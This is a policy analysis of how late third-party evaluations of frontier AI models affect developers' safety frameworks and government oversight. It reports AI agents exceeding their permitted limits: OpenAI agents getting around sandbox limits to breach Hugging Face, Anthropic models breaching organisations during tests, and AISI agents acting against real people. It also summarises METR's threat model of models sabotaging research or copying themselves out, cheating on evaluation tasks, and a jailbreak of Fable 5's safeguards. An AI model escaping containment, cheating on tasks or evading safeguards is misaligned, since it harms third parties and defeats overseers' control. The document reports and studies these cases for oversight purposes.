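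Internal evidence also varies in quality. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because employees answered with little thought and partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. If a developer published only the poll, readers would see a figure several times higher than the measured speed-up.

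OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents succeed on real research tasks, grouped by how long a person would need to do them. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

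These results come from real work, unlike those from METR's task suite. But nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce them, because the tasks come from the company's own research and it estimates both their length and the agents' success. Its researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents. The success rates will understate progress if the researchers hand over harder work as the models improve, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks on which agents fail.

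### Do time horizons show what a model can do at work?

Some critics think METR's figure is itself a poor guide to real work. If they are right, the same objection applies to all of these substitutes, since even a perfect forecast of METR's result would be an equally poor guide.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He begins with differences between the benchmark and real work that METR itself has listed. In the benchmark, software scores every task, the model never has to work with others, single mistakes seldom ruin the result, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it. METR's original study rated tasks for "messiness", meaning the features that make real work harder, and no model in the study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models date from 2025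 or earlier, so the 30% figure is out of date, but models may still do worse on messy tasks than on clean ones.

Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. Of the 35 task families he could identify from METR's main source of tasks, 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. His strongest criticism is of how METR measured the time humans take. METR had about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people from its employees' professional network. It paid them by the hour, so slower workers earned more, although it also paid bonuses for speed. ErnestScribbler's recalculation suggests that such errors affect a single model's horizon more than the doubling time.

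METR accepts part of the criticism. It likens its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, not someone who already knows the project, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In January 2026, it published Thomas Kwa's response to misinterpretations of the original study, which he co-wrote. Cheating is another problem, and Metavert cites METR's finding that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

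Naam tries to measure the gap with company data. He calculates from OpenAI's figures that its agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting in their favour for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. His figure for Google is about nine minutes. Estimates of METR's 80% horizon based on Epoch's index were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

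Part of this gap comes from how people count human time. Naam says an expert in a particular field may be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. If experts are ten times as fast, a three- to fourfold gap remains. The messiness of real work may explain the rest, or the conversion from Epoch's index may be wrong, since METR has not measured these models' horizons on the companies' own tasks.

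Naam also argues that the gap is widening, but whether it is depends on the success rate used. In a rough reconstruction, logistic curves through the midpoints of OpenAI's two groups of tasks cross 50% success at a task length of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That length doubles every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The same curves cross 80% at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, although this extends them well beyond the data. On this reading, agents got much better at finishing long tasks some of the time but hardly more reliable on short ones.

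Extrapolating METR's 50% horizon may therefore help track the pace of progress but still exaggerate the length of real tasks that a company can safely delegate. Benchmark-based estimates have the same bias because they are fitted to METR's values. Developers' records of real work avoid this bias but are the hardest to verify.

A long time horizon is more worrying evidence about cyberattacks than about automated research, because METR's clean, automatically scored tasks resemble cyberattacks more closely. An attacker who tries to break into a server finds out at once whether the attempt worked. Designing a research programme involves judgement that can't be scored automatically, and Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models did worse than people even at rating philosophical arguments.

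## What does the delay mean for developers' own safety decisions?

Developers decide whether to release a model mainly based on their own tests. They treat outside results as extra evidence, so a late result seldom postpones a launch. How much the delay matters depends on what the developer assumed while waiting for the result and what it can still change once the result arrives.

### What developers promise about outside tests

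Most large developers publish a framework, a policy that sets capability thresholds and describes the protections each one calls for. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every covered model goes through automated tests before release. Staff report the scores to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can determine whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may include tests by outsiders. If OpenAI thinks a release needs this deeper testing, it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". The group only makes recommendations; OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

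OpenAI has a lot of influence over what is feasible because it chooses when an evaluator first gets the model. A second policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. It is looser on this point, saying only that OpenAI "may solicit" input from outside experts.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for evaluations by the company and by external parties "as appropriate". According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's framework uses the same phrase about external evaluations. This wording doesn't require a developer to postpone a release until an outside result arrives. The EU's code of practice is firmer because signatories must use independent evaluators unless an exemption applies.

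Anthropic has a separate procedure for outside review of its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of all its current models together. The chief executive and another senior officer approve a report, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Outside reviewers receive it within a week, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments can come 37 days after the board gets the report, about as long as METR's median lag for models it tests after release. Anthropic wants outside review to come before the board's and may later require this. For now, a full outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and omits information readers need to judge the risk.

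Three recent launches did not wait for fuller outside results. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without a formal assessment from Apollo Research and Claude Opus 5.5 with only preliminary findings from METR, and OpenAI began its preview of GPT-5.6 Sol without a time horizon estimate that METR trusted. Three launches are too few to establish a general practice.

### What a late result can still change

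If an evaluator finds a dangerous capability weeks after release, the developer can respond in several ways.

| Response | What it can still prevent | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger refusals or filters | Further misuse through the developer's own service | Answers the model has already given |
| Closer monitoring | Misuse that continues or starts later | Attacks that have already succeeded |
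| Access for trusted users only | New use by everyone else | Code, plans and knowledge that users have kept |
| Withdrawal | All further public use of a hosted model | Theft of the weights, or copies people have downloaded |
| Delay of the next model | The same danger in a stronger form | Anything the current model has done |

Filters are probably the quickest safeguards to change, because a developer can tighten them without retraining the model. In plans that Anthropic (2026) first published in October 2024, separate programs check users' requests and the model's answers, and staff update the programs as new forms of misuse appear.

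Withdrawal goes further, but few companies have promised it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI committed to halting development at its highest thresholds but did not address withdrawing a released model. Anthropic mentioned withdrawal as a last resort, and xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system. Even complete withdrawal leaves the model's weights (its trained parameters) on the developer's computers, where somebody could steal them.

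None of these measures works on an open-weight model once people have copies, so the outside check has to come before release. OpenAI found a fairly efficient way to do this for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. Its staff fine-tuned the model as a malicious user might, to see how dangerous it could become. Because the experiment took a lot of resources, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating it, which still took several weeks.

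The harm a delay causes also depends on the type of danger. An attacker with a capable model might break into a server within hours, so many attacks may happen before an evaluation result that comes five weeks late. Making a biological weapon takes laboratory work and materials as well as advice, so a warning after five weeks might still give the developer time to cut off the model's help, although the user keeps whatever the model has already explained.

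### Late confirmations and late surprises

Most late results will probably confirm what the developer already believed. In those cases the safeguards stay as they are, and the delay does little harm. A late result can still be useful for the next model, as METR's study of GPT-5 was when METR had only two weeks to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

A late result that contradicts the developer's assessment is much more serious. It shows that the model had crossed a threshold the developer thought it had not reached, so people were using it without the protections the developer's own policy required. Suppose outside tests contradict the developer in one release out of twenty, and results arrive five weeks after release. Nineteen of the twenty results would not change the safeguards. The other would reveal five weeks of inadequate protection, which an evaluator twice as fast would have cut to two and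 a half.

A developer can avoid most of this risk by assuming that a model has dangerous capabilities until evidence shows otherwise. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. If the safeguards are already in place, a late result can only confirm that they are needed or allow the company to relax them. The burden of the delay then falls on legitimate users, who face refusals that may be unnecessary.

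Anthropic took a milder precaution with Claude Opus 4.6. It decided that the model did not cross its threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It therefore wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, published on 10 February 2026, five days after the release. METR's review of the report followed on 12 March.

Assuming the worst is disruptive at the highest thresholds, where a developer may not have suitable safeguards ready. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework called for halting further development at the "Critical" level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached that level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls, and said that government agencies and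 selected safety organisations would test the model. It also began rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, published in September, and began releasing the model two days later.

Dangers that nobody has thought of are the hardest to prepare for, because the developer has no safeguard to switch on in advance. Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve companies they assessed between 0 and 10% on their plans to identify kinds of risk that nobody had listed. Outside evaluators may be most useful for finding these risks, because they can try what the developer's own tests leave out.

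### How often developers test again

Test results from launch can become outdated even if the model stays the same, because people find better prompts and build better scaffolds. OpenAI accepts this and treats the results of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Safety frameworks therefore provide for later checks, usually several months apart.

Anthropic's first policy called for new evaluations every three months. In 2024, the company finished one round three days late, which it says gave staff time to improve elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. This was a reasonable response to time pressure, which outside evaluators also face, but it made each result older by the time the next one was due.

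Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the models that are public on a chosen date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. A model released just after that date could therefore go about seven months without a Risk Report. It would normally have a system card at release, and Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.

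OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its report on each of its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it is at least as safe as an earlier model under the EU code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. With frequent releases, the last exemption could apply most of the time. On about two out of three days between the releases of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI was less than a month from releasing its next record-setting model. But people may keep using the older model long after its successor appears.

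OpenAI can also run lighter tests when it updates a model or has reason to think the risk has changed. A surprising outside result would presumably qualify, and could lead to a new report if it undermined OpenAI's case for the model's safety. Microsoft's framework has a six-month interval as well, according to Stelling and colleagues. A leading model typically keeps its lead for seven weeks, so these six-month schedules are much too slow to make up for a missing outside result at launch.

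Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the group would have scored 54%.

Two of the study's findings are directly relevant to late evaluation results. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for monitoring released models for new kinds of risk, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more than its framework requires. The study predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. Anthropic now says that outside reviewers of its Risk Reports may publish criticism of the company as long as they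 protect confidential information, which partly addresses the lack of a promise not to interfere.

Other assessments have made similar complaints. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version clearly better than the old one but "underspecified", partly because OpenAI generally doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises the stronger security measures in the April 2026 version but finds that Google DeepMind still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

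### Is public release the right deadline?

In January 2025, METR argued that the danger from AI models often begins before public release, which weakens the case for measuring the delay from that date. Car crash tests can wait until just before a car goes on sale because they protect its buyers, but a powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, even while it remains inside the company. METR compared such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which require strict security long before anyone uses them.

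METR described three ways an unreleased model could cause harm: someone could steal it, employees could secretly misuse it, or the model could pursue goals its developer never intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. A test just before release can't prevent harm that has already happened, and does little to prevent theft at any stage. METR therefore wanted developers to forecast their next models' capabilities and, at a minimum, to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use. It also called for better security and monitoring, and more openness about unreleased models.

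Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, put the point more strongly in July 2026. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post quoted by Axios. In his view, a capable model with bad aims would already cause harm during training or the developer's own tests. If he is right, testing before internal use is also too late, and outside evaluators need to start testing during training.

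### The Hugging Face incident

Hobbhahn had a recent example. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability in what should have been a closed environment, but they got around the limits on their internet access. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

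OpenAI did not notice the breach in time to stop it. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The Next Web reported that OpenAI later admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

The unreleased model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to OpenAI (2026). The company afterwards deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. A rule requiring an outside result before public release would never have applied to this model, which strongly supports the claim that release is the wrong deadline for some risks.

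The incident is weaker evidence for simply testing earlier, because the agents caused the harm during OpenAI's own test of how well they could hack. A secure test environment and someone watching the agents would have helped more than an earlier result. OpenAI also disclosed separate incidents in which its models, running with reduced safeguards, reached the public internet during third parties' cyber evaluations, including one by AISI. Giving more outsiders early access to models with reduced safeguards could therefore add to the danger unless those outsiders can contain the models.

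The problem extended beyond OpenAI. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Some of these breaches may have gone unnoticed for months.

Outside investigators from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research reached OpenAI only after the attack. They worked there for six days and published their findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended. Charnock and colleagues note that they could not question the model or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

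OpenAI announced its main changes eight days before that report came out, although it may already have known some of the findings. It said it had paused one type of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also required closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computing. OpenAI apparently accepted these delays because of the incident, although no framework had tied them to a missing outside result.

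### Why wide release still matters

Hobbhahn's claim is too strong for misuse by outsiders, because release greatly increases the number of people who can attempt it. Suppose one person in a million would use a model for a serious attack. A company with 5,000 employees would then have a 0.5% chance of employing at least one such person, while a product with 100 million users would have about 100. More users also means more attempts to get past the model's safeguards, and a method that works can spread.

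In its original argument, METR conceded that testing before release can prevent many harms, such as cybercrime by customers, and called such tests probably necessary but insufficient. It prioritized earlier measures because others had neglected them.

The right deadline for a third-party evaluation depends on the risk. For misuse by customers, it is public release. Theft, sabotage and accidents during testing can happen before the public has heard of the model, so the first internal use is a better deadline for those risks, but outsiders usually don't know when it was.

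Developers' frameworks already cover some internal use as well as external release. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model with "High" cyber capability needs safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against its own unintended behaviour before large-scale internal use. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal rollouts of some models (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Anthropic publishes an analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already assessed, so staff may be using the model before the analysis appears.

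Developers carry out most of these internal checks themselves. An outside evaluator who gets a model two weeks before release can still help protect the public from misuse by customers, but the developer's staff may have been using the model for months by then. Only evaluators already working inside the company could have tested it when that use began, an arrangement Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow.

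## What does the delay mean for governments?

American and British law allows a developer to release a model before any outsider has finished testing it. The EU comes closer to requiring outside testing before release, but only through a code that developers can choose not to sign. Governments rely on a mix of agreements, requests and reporting duties, and a late test result has different consequences under each.

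| Arrangement | Who tests | When | If the result is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements with five developers | CAISI, sometimes with other US agencies | Before and after release | No announced deadline or penalty |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | US agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | The developer may release it anyway |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer and, with exceptions, independent evaluators | Before release in the EU | The Commission can investigate, demand changes and impose fines |
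| California and New York laws | The developer | Report due by release | The developer reports without it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditors | Yearly from 2028 | Audits don't follow the release schedule |
| United Kingdom | AISI | When the developer agrees | No legal consequence |

### CAISI's agreements

CAISI has renegotiated its predecessor's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

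The agreements cover tests before and after release. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. CAISI can therefore look for dangerous capabilities that ordinary customers would have trouble reaching.

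The announcement mentions no minimum testing period and no consequence if CAISI finishes late. It describes developers' improvements in response to the tests as voluntary. If CAISI needs another two weeks, the developer can wait or release the model anyway.

CAISI also has few resources to keep up with releases. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. One director lost the job within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has run the centre since. The government has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

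CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Federal officials may still learn what a new model can do before its release, but state governments and hospitals never see the results.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings. Others think more attention from the president could bring the centre more money, which might shorten its delays.

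### The 30-day window

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for early access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for this decision while a model is still in development.

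If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model early so that operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities, can strengthen their defences.

Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes the 30 days as access before public release, but the order counts back from the release to partners. If partners use a model for two weeks before the public gets it, the government could have had it for 44 days by public release. But 30 days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a developer that offered five days would still comply.

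A full window of 30 calendar days contains 20 to 22 weekdays, so it would just meet the EU code's benchmark of 20 business days. An earlier outline of the order gave the government 90 days, but the president postponed the signing after industry complained of overregulation, and the signed version gave it 30. Ninety days is almost twice as long as a leading model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. If every developer waited that long, none would lose its place to another, but the scheme is voluntary, and a company that stayed out could overtake those that joined.

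The order explicitly does not create any power to require a licence or approval before release. It also sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered. If the decision or the tests are not finished by the planned release date, the developer can still release the model that day.

The classified threshold applies only to cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that gives useful help with biological weapons but is mediocre at hacking. CAISI could still test such a model under its agreements, which cover national security more broadly.

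### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after the order, the government showed with Claude Fable 5 that it could stop a release by other means. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

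Governments had examined Fable 5 before its launch. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, AISI, several private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help.

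Amazon's researchers then found a narrower way round the safeguards. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) collects press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests.

The main events followed within three weeks:

- On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm in Washington, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees.
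- The same evening, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.
- On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations, which Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies.
- On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models.
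- On 1 July, Fable 5 became available worldwide again, 19 days after the suspension.

The government feared that hostile users could bypass the safeguards and use the model's hacking ability. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June said the administration had tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, which could take a few weeks. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

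The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard of no national security threat before that. White House officials said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the method, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company.

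Anthropic objected that the finding was minor. The company had received only verbal evidence from the government, and the demonstration it reviewed involved a few simple, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, no developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in use has similar weaknesses. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

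Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the White House to lift the controls, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. They probably knew more about the practical danger than most commentators, although many may have wanted to use the models in their work.

Anthropic later tested several weaker models on the same vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of these models could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

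If that is an accurate account of CAISI's view, it is hard to reconcile with the government's explanation of the directive. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). The government has not published its evaluation, so outsiders have to rely mainly on Anthropic's account of the technical evidence. Anthropic had a strong interest in getting its product back on sale.

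### From a jailbreak to a late capability result

The Fable 5 case concerned safeguards, and no capability test had come in late. Anthropic already knew that the underlying model was exceptionally good at hacking, which is why it had restricted Mythos 5. A longer testing period before release might not have prevented the suspension, since thousands of hours of testing had found nothing that stopped the launch.

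The remedy would also differ if a late test revealed an unexpected capability. Anthropic got Fable 5 back on sale in less than three weeks with a new filter and a set of commitments to the government. A developer surprised by a late test might have no suitable filter to improve. If no earlier model had the capability, the developer also couldn't use Anthropic's main defence, that weaker models could do the same.

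But the government would probably use the same tools again. The directive applied to foreigners, yet it cut off every customer because the Commerce Department had used a tool designed for goods that cross borders. Kessler confirmed that the department had not gone through the interagency review that an export licence would need, and said none was required. By sending a letter, the government could act within a day or so of hearing about the problem, but it had little time to check whether it was serious.

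A late finding also becomes more disruptive soon after launch. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, but the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain were already using it. AISI had helped test the safeguards, but this gave Britain no say in whether British users kept access.

Developers and governments also had no shared way to judge how serious the finding was. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A similar scale for late capability results would need to distinguish an unexpected, dangerous capability from a small increase over the previous model. The NSA's classified threshold may do this for cyberattacks,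 but users and foreign governments can't consult it.

The case could increase or reduce evaluators' access. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive might discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. Anthropic, however, promised to give government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to assign its own technical staff to work with the testers. It made these promises while the government held considerable power over its business. According to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter lifting the controls that the department could reimpose them if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

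### A release that waited for the government

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to give the model only to government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

OpenAI began its preview on 26 June with about 20 companies. Fortune (2026) describes an approval process in which OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback. The framework that the executive order required did not exist yet, so the two sides worked out the arrangement as they went. OpenAI's own testers also planned to spend two more weeks trying to defeat the safeguards before the wide launch.

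CAISI tested the model during the preview, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had clearance for a wide release. The government test therefore delayed the public launch, although no law required OpenAI to wait.

Under this arrangement, each extra week of testing would have delayed OpenAI's wide release by a week, whereas CAISI's agreements let a developer launch while the tests continue. The arrangement also kept the number of users small while the government looked for problems. OpenAI said that staggered releases were not its preferred approach, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process wasn't "quite" optimal.

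It is hard to tell how voluntary such a request is. Two weeks before the preview, the government had forced a competitor to withdraw its best model. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the executive order. An administration official had told Axios in June that any future model at the level of Mythos would need to go through the government before release, which amounts to the approval requirement that the order says it does not create.

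### The unpublished framework

Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day. The White House would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

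The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News checked again, and it appears to have stayed unpublished through the autumn. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it includes a minimum testing period, a deadline for the government's decision or a rule for unfinished tests. That means a company can't plan a launch around the government's tests unless officials tell it privately what to expect.

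The government has a better reason to keep the cyber tests themselves secret. If the tasks were public, developers could train models on them, and attackers could learn which capabilities worry the government most. But publishing how long a testing period lasted would reveal neither the tasks nor the government's concerns.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the NSA can catch its mistakes. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, and they already have secure facilities and contracts with the Defense Department.

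It also calls on NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The order gives none, so a bank or utility can't tell whether it qualifies for early access to a model that attackers may soon have too.

The federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost. An extra week of review would take up almost a quarter of a 30-day window. The proposal would make a result easier to trust but could also delay it, unless the assessors started work while the model was still in development.

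In late September, the White House added a second voluntary arrangement. Six companies signed a one-page accord that commits them to internal controls and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the reported milestones is a deadline for outsiders to test a new model, so the accord does little about late evaluation results for now.

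### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far third-party evaluators took part. The law does not require third-party evaluators to take part, so a developer can report that no outsider tested the model and release it the same day.

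New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach. Both laws also require developers to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These reports may alert a state to some dangers after release, but usually only once something has gone wrong. If nobody has yet misused a capability and no evaluator has measured it, developers have no incident to report.

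Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. These audits could show whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but they are too infrequent to replace testing each new model. A new model takes the lead on Epoch AI's index about every seven weeks, so around seven models could do so between audits.

### The EU's duties and powers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. The duty to use outside evaluators is in the code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign when the code appeared in 2025. A company that has not signed must show in some other way that it complies.

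Signatories to the code have to assess a model's risks before they put it on the EU market. Independent evaluators must take part unless the model qualifies as similarly safe under the code or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none. If neither exception applies and the outside tests are unfinished, the developer should wait to release the model. But the developer and the evaluators may disagree about how much time is adequate, because the code gives 20 business days only as an example.

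The developer must also send a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by release. The code lets the developer deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim version. EU officials may therefore wait three weeks after a launch for the full report, even if the developer follows the rules.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for these models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

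A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a systemic risk, so a late finding by an outside evaluator can still lead to official action. The Commission will probably take longer to use these powers, even in an emergency, than the Commerce Department took to send Anthropic a letter. But developers know in advance which law applies and can challenge the decision, which is closer to the process Anthropic asked for in June.

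### British tests without a statute

No British law requires a developer to give AISI a model or to wait for its findings. AISI relies on companies to cooperate, and they have often given it access before release, though sometimes for only a few days. If AISI finds a serious danger, it can tell the developer and advise ministers, but it can't block the release.

AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's, which lets it do more with the access it gets, but some of its testing was still interrupted for a long time in 2026. In August, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then paused its highest-risk cyber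 evaluations while it tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reviewed the design of its tests.

AISI had resumed most of its evaluation work by 1 October. During the pause, developers had no legal duty to delay a release until AISI could test the model. The pause was sensible after such an incident, but it shows how quickly a government can lose its own source of evidence, and why pressure to test faster is risky.

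### Open-weight models

Governments have the least influence over open-weight models from foreign developers. They can download and test such a model without anyone's permission, but usually only after everyone else can too. By then the developer can no longer recall the model, because people have their own copies.

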